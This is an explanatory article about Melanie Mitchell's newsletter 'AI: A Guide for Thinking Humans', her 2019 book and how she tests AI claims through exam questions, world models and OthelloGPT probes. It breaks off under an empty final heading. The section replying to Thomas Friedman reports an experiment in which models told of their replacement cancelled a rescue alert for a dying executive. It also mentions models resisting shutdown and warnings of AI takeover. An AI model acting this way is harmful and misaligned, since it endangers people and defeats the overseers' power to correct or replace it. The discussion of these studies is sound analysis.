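# Melanie Mitchell's newsletter "AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans": its origins, its format and its relation to the 2019 book

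## What is the newsletter, when did it begin and who reads it?

*AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans* is a free newsletter about artificial intelligence by the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She has written it since at least February 2023 and usually posts every month or two. Most posts are about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a typical post, Mitchell examines whether a claim about what these systems can do is true. The name shortens the title of her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, which the Santa Fe Institute's *New book* (2019) described as a look at how AI works and its realistic limits.

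Mitchell studied physics, astronomy and mathematics at Brown University, where Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* got her interested in AI. While teaching high-school mathematics in New York, she decided to work in the field, and she telephoned Hofstadter repeatedly until she reached him and got an internship. She followed him to the University of Michigan in 1984 and finished her doctorate there in 1990, under Hofstadter and John Holland, a pioneer of genetic algorithms. Her thesis project was Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters, such as finding the change to pqrs that matches changing abc to abd. Her research still centres on abstraction and analogy, which means forming a general concept from a few cases and then recognising it in a new situation. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), she called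 analogy-making "a fundamental mechanism of thought". She worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Oregon Graduate Institute and Portland State University, and is now the James B. Alley Jr. Professor at the Santa Fe Institute. Her website lists six books that she wrote or edited.

The Santa Fe Institute is an independent research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, such as economies, insect colonies and brains. Substack hosts the newsletter. It emails writers' posts to readers and keeps them on the web, and each writer decides whether to charge.

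### The launch

The earliest post with a firm date is "Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate-Level Exams?", dated 9 February 2023, though there may be earlier ones. The date comes from The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*, a podcast interview with Mitchell from the end of March that year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, ten weeks before the post, and reports were circulating that it could pass university exams.

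Mitchell does not seem to have explained publicly why she started the newsletter. Its one-line description is "I write about interesting new developments in AI", and her website recommends it to people who want announcements of her articles and discussions of AI topics. Neither description includes her motive, so the dates are almost the only evidence for it.

Researchers soon noticed the newsletter. By 1 March 2023 Mitchell had published *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, about a set of grid puzzles called ARC, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC, called it a "great post" that day in a tweet that upcarta's *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* (2023) reproduces. In the same month *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*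 (2023) cited "Mitchell, 2023" for the point that there was little systematic evidence of how well ChatGPT did on university exams. The citation is probably to the February post, though Mitchell also published academic papers on LLMs around then.

The March interview also showed how quickly the examples in this kind of writing can go out of date. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which did much better on standardised exams than the model Mitchell had tested, and Rutt joked that ten years seemed to have passed since 9 February. Mitchell's example was only seven weeks old and already about a superseded model, but she replied that her concerns about giving these exams to language models still applied. In many of the later posts too, a reader has to separate the example from the more general argument she draws from it.

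### What a subscriber gets

All issues of *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans* are free, according to Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters. Mitchell is the only regular author.

Most of the newsletter consists of long explanations for people without a technical background. The ARC post is typical. It opens with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name, and then discusses the ordinary concept "on top of", which people extend from cats on televisions to being on top of one's work. Figures show two image generators failing to draw a television on top of a cat. Mitchell then walks through two puzzles, inviting the reader to try the harder one before going on, and reports that the best program in a public competition had solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. She also describes one puzzle in English to ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and neither solves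 it. She ends by promising a sequel about her own group's work.

Some of Mitchell's posts are technical, but their tone is still conversational. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, from mid-2024, begins with a warning that she is going "into the weeds". Her September 2025 reply to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman starts with a text message from her mother, who had set her one of his columns on AI as homework for their weekly call.

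Mitchell also publishes much shorter posts between the long ones. Some tell subscribers about a column she has written for *Science*, and one announces a podcast she hosted for the Santa Fe Institute. In May 2025 she wrote an obituary of David Cope, a composer and pioneer of computer-generated music, four days after his death. In June 2025 she cross-posted an interview from another newsletter, *Who We Are To Each Other*, in which Nordell asked her about the assumptions behind the idea of "intelligence" in AI. She added a note saying what the conversation covered and that she hoped her subscribers would read it.

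Mitchell's archive page, as it stood in late 2025, gives a continuous run of nearly fourteen months:

| Date | Post | Kind | Likes | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 Aug 2024 | The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence | Same title and date as a *Science* column | 111 | 27 |
| 21 Sep 2024 | Podcast on "The Nature of Intelligence" | Notice | 142 | 39 |
| 21 Oct 2024 | The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up | Essay on three research papers | 319 | 35 |
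| 23 Dec 2024 | Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning? | Essay on a new model's ARC score | 272 | 42 |
| 13 Feb 2025 | LLMs and World Models, Part 1 | Essay | 284 | 14 |
| 13 Feb 2025 | LLMs and World Models, Part 2 | Essay | 208 | 46 |
| 21 Mar 2025 | AI learns to reason (or does it?) | Notice of a *Science* column | 142 | 17 |
| 8 May 2025 | David Cope | Obituary | 100 | 27 |
| 26 Jun 2025 | How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI | Cross-post | not shown | not shown |
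| 24 Jul 2025 | Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing | Notice of a *Science* column | 97 | 20 |
| 15 Sep 2025 | Magical Thinking on AI | Essay replying to Friedman | 438 | 119 |
| 6 Oct 2025 | Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans? | Essay on her group's research | 176 | 32 |

(A world model, the subject of the February 2025 pair, is an internal representation that captures how some part of the world works and supports predictions about it. Researchers define the term in different ways.)

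Each essay drew at least 176 likes, and no other post with a like count got more than 142. Subscribers apparently prefer what Mitchell writes for the newsletter itself to pointers to her work elsewhere. The comment counts fit this pattern less well, since the podcast notice drew 39 comments and the first part of the world-models essay drew 14.

### How often it appears

Not counting the cross-post, the table lists eleven posts in 417 days, or about one every six weeks. The spacing is uneven, with two essays published on a single day in February 2025 and an eleven-week gap between the Cope obituary and the next post Mitchell wrote herself.

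Reletter describes the newsletter as monthly. Posts came out slightly less often than that in the period the table covers, but the description may be right for the earlier period. Around December 2025, Reletter counted 27 issues, and its list of recent posts omitted the one from October. If the count is otherwise correct, about 17 posts came out between February 2023 and the start of the table, or roughly one a month. The pace therefore probably slowed somewhat after the first year and a half.

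At least two more posts followed. One, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, is a written version of Mitchell's *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”* (2025), a keynote lecture she gave on 4 December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. She wrote it for "all my readers who weren't at NeurIPS 2025". It is among her longest posts and includes six principles for testing AI systems, case studies from research on animals and babies, and footnotes.

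The latest known post, *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, is from June 2026 and takes under a minute to read. In it, Mitchell links to her essay that The Yale Review published on 8 June. Jagged intelligence means that a system does very well on some problems and fails on others that look similar. Mitchell says the journal's editors chose the phrase as the title and turned down hers, "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". She also writes that she is working on a few pieces for the newsletter and hopes to post them soon.

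### Who reads it

In June 2026, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans* had more than 61,000 free subscribers and no paid ones, according to Sidestack, an independent directory of Substack newsletters. The same page lists free subscriber counts for some of the newsletters Mitchell recommends: 132,000 for Jack Clark's weekly *Import AI*, 196,000 for Sebastian Raschka's more technical *Ahead of AI*, 42,000 for Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine*, which covers technology and labour, and 12,000 for Chollet's newsletter. Mitchell's subscriber list is large for a newsletter that appears about every six weeks, but much smaller than the biggest in the field. Subscriber counts don't show how many people open the emails.

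The readers who can be identified are those who have written about the newsletter in public, including journalists. In *Dispatches from Cydonia*, apparently from 2023, the science writer John Pavlus put Mitchell on a short list of people worth reading about AI because she "calls balls and strikes in her newsletter like a scientific umpire". He particularly valued her ability to challenge both enthusiasts and credulous researchers coolly, without making outrage her brand. Pavlus already knew her work well and had interviewed her for *Quanta* in 2021. The trade press also uses the newsletter as a source of news. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of magical thinking about AI* reports on the September 2025 post.

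Other newsletter writers read Mitchell's and gain readers from it. Substack lets authors recommend one another, and Wilson, who writes *Good Computer*, recommends hers. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, told his subscribers that "more than a few of you" had found him through her recommendation. He found her articles and books when he began exploring generative AI, and says they helped him form a picture of how the tools work. Some writers cite her posts in their own arguments. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin sent readers to Mitchell's fact-check of the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% risk that AI will kill everyone.

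Chollet is the clearest example of a reader among researchers, although he is not a neutral judge of a post that had just praised his puzzles. The neuroscientist David Eagleman interviewed Mitchell for his podcast, Inner Cosmos, and the page for the episode, *What do babies, animals, and AI have in common*, lists her NeurIPS post first in its further reading. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, discussed what appears to be the October 2025 post and objected that ARC puzzles partly test whether the solver can guess what the puzzle's author had in mind.

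Lay readers are visible mainly in the comments. Under the June 2026 notice, someone who says they are "no expert" calls the Yale Review essay the clearest explanation of LLMs they have read, and says they have also read the 2019 book. A commenter on the NeurIPS post remembers the book's chapter on metaphor and wonders whether science needs a new metaphor to make negative results respectable. So at least some of the book's readers followed her to the newsletter, though how many is unknown. Commenters are not a representative sample of subscribers. Even the Friedman post, which has by far the most comments in the table, drew only 119, equal to about 0.2% of the 2026 mailing list, and people with strong views or their own work to promote are more likely to comment.

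Some readers usefully rerun Mitchell's examples on newer models. The ARC post includes a small puzzle about a stack of objects that ChatGPT and GPT-3 got wrong. After GPT-4 came out, a reader reported that it solved the puzzle and Google's Bard did not, but didn't conclude much from one data point. Three years later, a reader of the Yale Review essay gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an arithmetic problem about kiwis, with a distracting detail that had tripped up earlier LLMs, and the model solved it. The reader then made some of the kiwis blue and spiky, and the model still counted them as kiwis. When the reader asked, outside the arithmetic problem, what a small blue fruit with spikes might be, the model answered that it was not a kiwi and might be poisonous. The reader's theory was that this uneven performance comes from how a question is worded.

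## What does the newsletter carry on from the 2019 book?

In the newsletter, Mitchell still asks most of the questions from her book. The central one is whether a machine that does well at a task understands what it is doing, and her answer in the book was no. She also predicted that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual abilities, was still far off. The book came out in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it covers none of the systems on which readers now rerun her examples. Seven years later, her prediction is more doubtful than her argument about understanding.

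### The book's argument

The book opens with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where Hofstadter, Mitchell's former adviser, told the company's engineers that AI terrified him. His fear began with Ray Kurzweil's books on the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours. He worried less about machines hurting people than about the prospect that AI might succeed by fairly simple means, which would make human thought look trivial and turn people into "relics". He had been shaken by a program that composed music in the style of Chopin. Mitchell wrote an obituary of the program's author, David Cope, for the newsletter in 2025.

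Mitchell did not share Hofstadter's alarm, and much of the book explains how the AI of the 2010s worked and where it failed. The most successful systems were neural networks, programs made of layers of simulated neurons. To train one to recognise dogs, engineers give it many labelled photographs. The first layer receives the pixels, each layer passes a transformed version to the next, and the last produces an answer. When the answer is wrong, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each connection between neurons contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the connections slightly. Engineers don't give the network a definition of a dog, so training can make it rely on any feature of the photographs that improves its answers, including features that have nothing to do with dogs.

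In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, a newsletter post from February 2025, Mitchell looks back at examples from what she calls "the before times". A network trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph included a ruler, because photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions in the researchers' data. A language model that seemed to judge whether one sentence implies another had relied on clues such as how many words the two sentences shared, and it did far worse when those clues didn't help. A program that was very good at the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at bricks, played badly once researchers shifted the paddle's height by a few pixels. These systems were brittle because each had learned a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives right answers on familiar data without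 a grasp of the concept being tested.

In the book, Mitchell connected this weakness to racial bias and to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to force an error. She attributed it to the machines' lack of common sense, meaning what people know about objects, animals and each other but rarely put into words. She thought superintelligence would require common sense and saw no sign that anyone was close to building it into machines, so she wrote, "I don't believe that machine 'superintelligence' is anywhere on the horizon."

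She had been blunter a year earlier, in a November 2018 New York Times op-ed, where she wrote that she had seen earlier predictions of imminent human-level AI fail and was certain that the latest ones would too. *Melanie Miller says as someone who has worked in AI for decades* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog that gets her surname wrong, called the op-ed "spot-on" about the hype. The post's writer, like Mitchell, had started a doctorate at the end of the previous AI boom, and people who have lived through one bust probably find it easier to expect another.

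Most reviewers took the book as reassurance. Peter Kassan, a programmer writing in *Skeptic*, called it "the most intelligent book on the subject" and praised Mitchell's caution, though his headline, "Ten Years Away…and Always Will Be", went further than she had. *Kirkus Reviews* found some of the book too abstruse but most of it "surprisingly lucid". Barbara Spindel, in *The Christian Science Monitor*, also expected it to calm readers, but found it odd that Mitchell, after explaining that machines lack common sense, says she is eager to help give it to them. Spindel doubted that everyone would think this a good idea.

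Mitchell does not seem to have published a revised edition of the book. She still cited "my 2019 book" by page number in February 2025, and the biographical note under her June 2026 essay lists the book without mentioning a newer version. She has updated the book's material in the newsletter and in her magazine pieces.

### The street-crossing photograph

Page 236, which she cited, has a photograph of a street scene as a driver might see it, with a crosswalk, a man, a dog and a woman on a cell phone. Mitchell reprints it in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* and lists what a person gets from it almost at once. People understand why the pedestrians and the dog are behaving as they are, and guess how they are related. They also predict what will probably happen next and plan what they would do if they were driving. They can answer counterfactual questions too, and Mitchell asks how the photograph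 would change if the dog belonged to the man, and what would happen if an approaching driver loudly honked the horn.

Answering the second question takes a lot of knowledge. Most people would expect the woman to look up, and perhaps the dog to bolt and pull her off course, in which case the driver should be ready to brake. To predict this, they have to know that loud noises startle animals, that a dog on a leash can pull the person holding it, and that someone on the phone may not have noticed the car. Mitchell calls these intuitive models of physics, biology and psychology. Together they make up the kind of world model she has in mind, one that is compressed, can simulate what would happen, and is built around causes.

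In 2019 Mitchell used the photograph to show what vision systems of the time lacked. They could label a person, a dog and a car, but had no way to work out what effect the horn would have. In 2025 she used it to assess a much bolder claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately is thereby learning a world model. She asked whether this would be the kind of model people use to understand the street scene, and wrote that she knew of little evidence that LLMs have such detailed causal models. A year later she told Riley that LLMs still did not have the world models needed to deal with novelty.

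The picture is a weaker test than it used to be. Chatbots that accept images can now describe a scene like this one and give a sensible answer about the horn. That answer might come from something like a person's model of the street, or from the many descriptions of dogs and car horns in the training text, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. The main change from the book to the newsletter is that Mitchell could point to a failure in 2019, but with LLMs she often has to explain a success. In the post she considers three explanations: that the models retrieve something close to what they memorised, that they have learned far more shortcuts than older systems but still brittle ones, or that they have robust world models.

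Failures have also become harder to interpret. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* is the transcript of a Princeton event that Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist there, opened with talks based on their books. In it, Narayanan discusses one of Mitchell's examples. She had asked ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant in it, and it drew a room with an elephant and assured her that there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and could not see what the generator had drawn. The false assurance therefore resulted from how OpenAI had connected the two programs, and is weak evidence about whether either of them understands "without".

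### The reply to Thomas Friedman

Mitchell returned to superintelligence in "Magical Thinking on AI", her September 2025 reply to Friedman's columns. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman draws heavily on his friend Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and argues that AI is so unlike earlier technology that the US and China must regulate it together. According to The Decoder, Mitchell's general complaint is that he attributes mysterious powers to AI when its abilities come from human data and fairly simple mechanisms. She worries that, given his readership, such myths will shape what the public believes.

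One of Friedman's examples is translation. Mundie told him that companies had trained their early models on internet text, mostly in English but with some in other languages, and then "one day" realised that the AI could translate between them, although nobody had programmed it to. Mitchell attributes this to the training data. She had seen a stronger version of the claim in 2023, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it supposedly had not been trained to know. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that Google's paper listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data, BuzzFeed News reported. Melanie Mitchell hoped that a journalist would use the broadcast as a case study in how not to cover AI, according to The Daily Beast's *60 Minutes Made a Shockingly Wrong Claim About Google’s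 AI Chatbot Bard*.

Friedman's version is more careful than the broadcast's, at least in this column. He says that the other languages were in the data, and Mundie compares the model to a child in a multilingual home who "simply absorbed them through exposure". A defender could say that this is accurate and still important, because developers found the ability without having planned it. That is a good reason to test new models thoroughly, but it does not make the ability mysterious. Yet Friedman treats it as the start of an era in which machines improve autonomously.

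Friedman's more alarming example is an experiment by researchers working with Anthropic. They told leading models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that the same executive was lying unconscious in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. More than half of the models cancelled the rescue alert, although their instructions were to cancel only false alarms. Friedman concludes that models are getting better at "scheming against us". Mitchell again attributes the behaviour to training data. She made the same point more briefly on Bluesky that October, when The Guardian ran a story about models that resist being turned off, writing that "much more likely, they are role-playing". She told Riley that politicians half believe the talk of devious machines and make policy around it.

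Someone who shares Friedman's concern could accept the role-playing explanation and still worry, because if a company gives a model control of real alarms, a model playing a saboteur does as much harm as a malicious one. But the explanation affects what to do. If a model learned the behaviour from stories about rogue computers, different training might remove it, and a scenario this contrived is a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use.

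On superintelligence, Friedman quotes Mundie's prediction that people will find they have created "a new species". He also compares the world to water at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, a tenth of a degree below boiling. According to The Decoder, Mitchell responds that such claims lack scientific evidence and rest on Mundie's remarks and media reports. Some scientists do share Friedman's concern. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who compares AI to a cute tiger cub that may want to kill its owner when it grows up. A defender of Friedman could reasonably argue for caution, because nobody should wait for proof of a danger that might be irreversible, but that argument doesn't show that the world is as close to a drastic change as he suggests.

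They also disagree about who should regulate AI. Mundie's first principle is that only AI can do it, because people are too slow. He wants a "trust adjudicator" in every AI system that the US and China build together. It would check each action against a country's written laws and, where no law applies, against common moral beliefs such as honesty. He and some colleagues have tried a small version by training an LLM on 200 fables from two countries, and he says it showed promise. Mitchell wants humans to lead regulation. Friedman's column supports her, since he writes that machines may already be getting too smart for ethical controls, and the adjudicator would be a machine too. Human-led regulation could allow for some automatic checking, which his defenders could fairly say is necessary because people cannot check every decision an autonomous drone fleet makes.

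The case for cooperation between the US and China does not depend on AI being a "new species". Friedman still uses the phrase in a later New York Times column, *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR*, but he now bases the urgency on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. That danger exists whether or not the attacking system understands anything, so dismissing it as "magical thinking" would be a poor answer.

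### How the forecast has fared

Mitchell has long relied on the history of failed predictions. At a public debate in Canada in June 2023, she and Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer, argued against the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI research does not pose an existential threat. At the start, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. In the discussion under that post, a critic complained that Mitchell seemed to dismiss the danger as "ungrounded speculation" because past fears had been overblown. She adds more cases in *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and there is now a shortage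 of them. She also mentions Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that models might do everything software engineers do within six to twelve months, which means by January 2027 at the latest.

The critic is right that a run of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next one, but eventually one has to look at what the systems can do, and by late 2026 they could do a great deal. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day. *After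 the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics that September.

The phrase "on the horizon" does not give a date. Mitchell was right if she meant that superintelligence would not arrive within a few years, since no known system is far better than people at nearly everything. Her forecast is much harder to defend if she meant that nothing in the AI of 2019 was leading towards it, because LLMs are neural networks that learn by back-propagation, the method she explains in the book. Her reason for the forecast also looks weaker now. She expected machines to need common sense before they could surpass us, but they have solved mathematical problems that no person had been able to solve, and no one has shown that they have common sense. Mathematics may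 be a special case because a computer can check the answers, and nobody knows how many other fields will turn out to be similar.

Some computer scientists still agree with her. That September, Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all, and that making LLMs larger will not be nearly enough. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. By contrast, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warns that AI systems could take over, and Hinton warns that people may be unable to control machines smarter than themselves. These are predictions, and Hinton's earlier prediction about radiologists was wrong. But Christiano's reason is uncomfortable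 for Mitchell because it is close to her own point about shortcuts. Training rewards a high score, so models learn whatever raises the score, which may not be what people wanted. Mitchell uses this in the book to explain why machines are less capable than they look, whereas Christiano thinks it makes capable machines dangerous.

None of this refutes the book's argument about understanding. The Riemann proof does rule out memorisation, the crudest sceptical explanation, because the training data contained no proof to memorise. But a system can find steps that Lean accepts without knowing what a dog will do when a horn sounds. Some critics of the proof are concerned instead with what humans understand. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof gives people insight, and that this one has not done so. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett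 quotes, says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Both complaints would stand even if Claude understood the proof perfectly.

Separating the forecast from the argument weakens Mitchell's case somewhat. In 2019, she expected machines to fall short because they lacked understanding. If a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding in her sense, it is fair to ask what difference understanding makes. In The Yale Review, she answers that it makes abilities more reliable. People who are good at one kind of problem are usually good at similar ones, but this is not true of machines with jagged intelligence. That claim is narrower than the one in the book and easier to test.

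She has also become less sure about the future. In 2018 she was certain that forecasts of human-level AI would fail. In March 2026 she told Riley that the speed of AI's rise had been surprising and that the disagreement among experts showed how uncertain things were. By June she was writing that it is unclear whether anyone is much closer to predicting AI's future accurately. In August she described AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, in Quanta Magazine's podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which also covered recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics. She does not seem to have revisited the 2019 forecast in public since the Riemann proof.

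## How does a post test a claim about AI?

When Mitchell doubts a claim about AI, she examines the experiment behind it and asks what else could have produced the result. For "Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate-Level Exams?", from February 2023, she also ran a small test herself. In her two posts on world models, from February 2025, she relied on other people's experiments, one of which had already changed her mind.

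### The MBA question

Christian Terwiesch, who teaches operations management at the Wharton business school, gave ChatGPT questions from his MBA final exam and graded the answers. He wrote in *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (2023) that it would have received a B to B-. Fortune (2023) reported the grade that week, along with his warning that ChatGPT could not handle the more advanced questions.

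Two of the answers got an A+. One question describes a plant that refines iron ore in seven steps and asks which step is the bottleneck, the one that limits the plant's output. It gives the capacity of most steps, but the student has to work out the capacity of the second reactor, which holds 200 tons of iron for four hours at a time. That reactor can therefore process 50 tons an hour, less than any other step. The other question is about a business that sells antique paintings for four times what it pays and replaces its stock 1.5 times a year. To bring in $3 million a year, it must spend $750,000 a year on paintings, so it needs about $500,000 worth in stock at any time.

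Mitchell took one of Terwiesch's A+ questions, probably one of these two, and wrote a new one that tested the same concept with a different story. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, a 2023 column for *Science*, she called ChatGPT's response "incoherent". She explained on The Jim Rutt Show why one bad answer bothered her. Exams are useful because we expect a student who passes to answer other questions about the same concepts and to cope with them at work, but nobody had shown that a chatbot's score predicts either.

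Mitchell saw two ways in which ChatGPT might have earned its grade without grasping the concepts. One is data contamination, which inflates a model's score because its training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. Exam writers often reuse old questions with new details, so questions very similar to a new one may have been online for years. Terwiesch based the iron-ore question on a teaching case he published in 2002, and ChatGPT may well have learned from discussions of it.

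The best evidence of contamination at the time came from computer programming. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a finding that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a site for coding contests, and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested it on easy problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. OpenAI had checked its exam questions for contamination by searching the training data for matching strings of 50 characters. That method would miss a question if someone had changed the names and numbers.

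The other possibility is that the system used a shortcut. Mitchell's column mentions a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems used to score and compare AI systems) that was supposed to measure reasoning. Answers containing words like "not" were right more often than others, so a system could score well by looking for those words. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* quotes a newsletter post in which she warns more generally that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

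In Terwiesch's paper, ChatGPT gave a right answer with bad reasoning behind it. Asked for the bottleneck in a cranberry plant, it correctly named the dryer, which can process 600 barrels an hour. But it had also calculated that the receiving station could handle only 300 barrels an hour, when the true figure is 2,812.5. That error would have made the station the bottleneck. Terwiesch gave the answer a C at best, though it would have earned full marks on a multiple-choice exam.

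Mitchell reports testing the claim with only one rewording of one question. ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, so a single bad answer could have been bad luck. Her test shows that an A+ on one question did not guarantee a sensible answer to a similar one, but not how often ChatGPT failed in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite her example with approval, wrote that "a more elaborate experiment along these lines would be valuable".

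### From a look-up table to a simulator

The world-model posts address a vaguer claim, made by Sutskever, that LLMs have learned world models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell draws on three published definitions to explain what would count as a world model. It should capture causes in an abstract or compressed form, be relevant to the system's tasks, and take little work to use.

She then borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can help someone answer. Her examples come from the solar system:

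| Kind of model | Example | A question it can help answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look-up table | A list of memorised answers | Only the questions on the list |
| Map | A flat picture of the planets | Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
| Orrery | A mechanical model with moving planets | If Mercury and Earth are aligned today, where will they be tomorrow? |
| Simulator | A detailed model of gravity | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun's mass grew by 5%? |

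An orrery reproduces the planets' motion but not the forces that cause it, so it can't show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell thinks people use something like a simulator to make sense of the street-crossing photograph in her book. She thinks the evidence about LLMs suggests something simpler than a simulator. Some LLMs represent words or place names in a way that preserves how they relate in space or time, which is like a map. LLMs can also keep track of who is doing what in a story, which is a bit like an orrery.

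It is easier to agree on whether an AI system can answer a particular kind of question than on whether it has a world model. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, researchers split almost evenly on the related question of whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### OthelloGPT

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell examines what may be the most cited evidence for world models, a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square, and one has to replay the game to find out.

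Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on 20 million Othello games that a simulator had generated by choosing legal moves without any strategy. The network, OthelloGPT, is tiny by LLM standards. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a sequence of squares such as E3, D3, C5, OthelloGPT had to produce a legal next move. It learned to do this almost perfectly, although the researchers never gave it the rules or a board.

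Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether OthelloGPT kept track of the board internally. A probe is a small separate program trained to extract some fact from a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input. The researchers trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. They started with linear probes, which can do little more than add up the activations with different weights. If a linear probe works, the information must already be in the activations in a simple form. The linear probes worked badly, so the researchers tried nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. With activations from the seventh of OthelloGPT's eight layers, these classified about 98% of the squares correctly.

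This evidence impressed other prominent researchers but did not persuade Mitchell. The probes were trained to name the contents of each square, which OthelloGPT never was. If the activations were only a compressed record of the moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to replay the game from that record, and the probe, rather than OthelloGPT, would be computing the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still includes the same warning about the result.

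Two parts of the original study weaken this objection, though Mitchell covers them briefly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues also ran nonlinear probes on a network with random, untrained connections. Those probes were wrong 26.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the trained network, so the probes alone cannot explain the trained network's result. Training might still just have made the record of moves easier to read. In an intervention that Mitchell mentions only in a footnote, the researchers also altered the activations so that the probes decoded a different board. OthelloGPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is harder to attribute to the probes.

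A simpler result changed Mitchell's mind. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) went back to linear probes but changed the labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty". "Mine" means the color of the player whose turn it is, so it alternates between black and white. With activations from layer 7, the new probes were right 99.5% of the time.

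The relabelling worked because OthelloGPT plays both sides. Roughly speaking, it uses the same pattern of activations for "this square belongs to the current player" whether that player is black or white. A linear probe trained to detect black discs would have to interpret that pattern one way on odd moves and the opposite way on even moves, which a weighted sum can't do. Li and colleagues had labelled the discs by colour, as a human spectator would. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels succeeded even on a single-layer version of the network.

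Mitchell reports in the post that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding of Nanda and colleagues and failed, and that she is still impressed. She had objected that the earlier probes were too powerful, but the new ones were too weak for that to explain the result. Nanda's group also changed the encoded board directly, and the predicted moves changed to match, so she accepts that the encoding is causal and relevant to the task. Two items on her list remained: whether the encoding is abstract and whether it is easy to use.

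### The bag of heuristics

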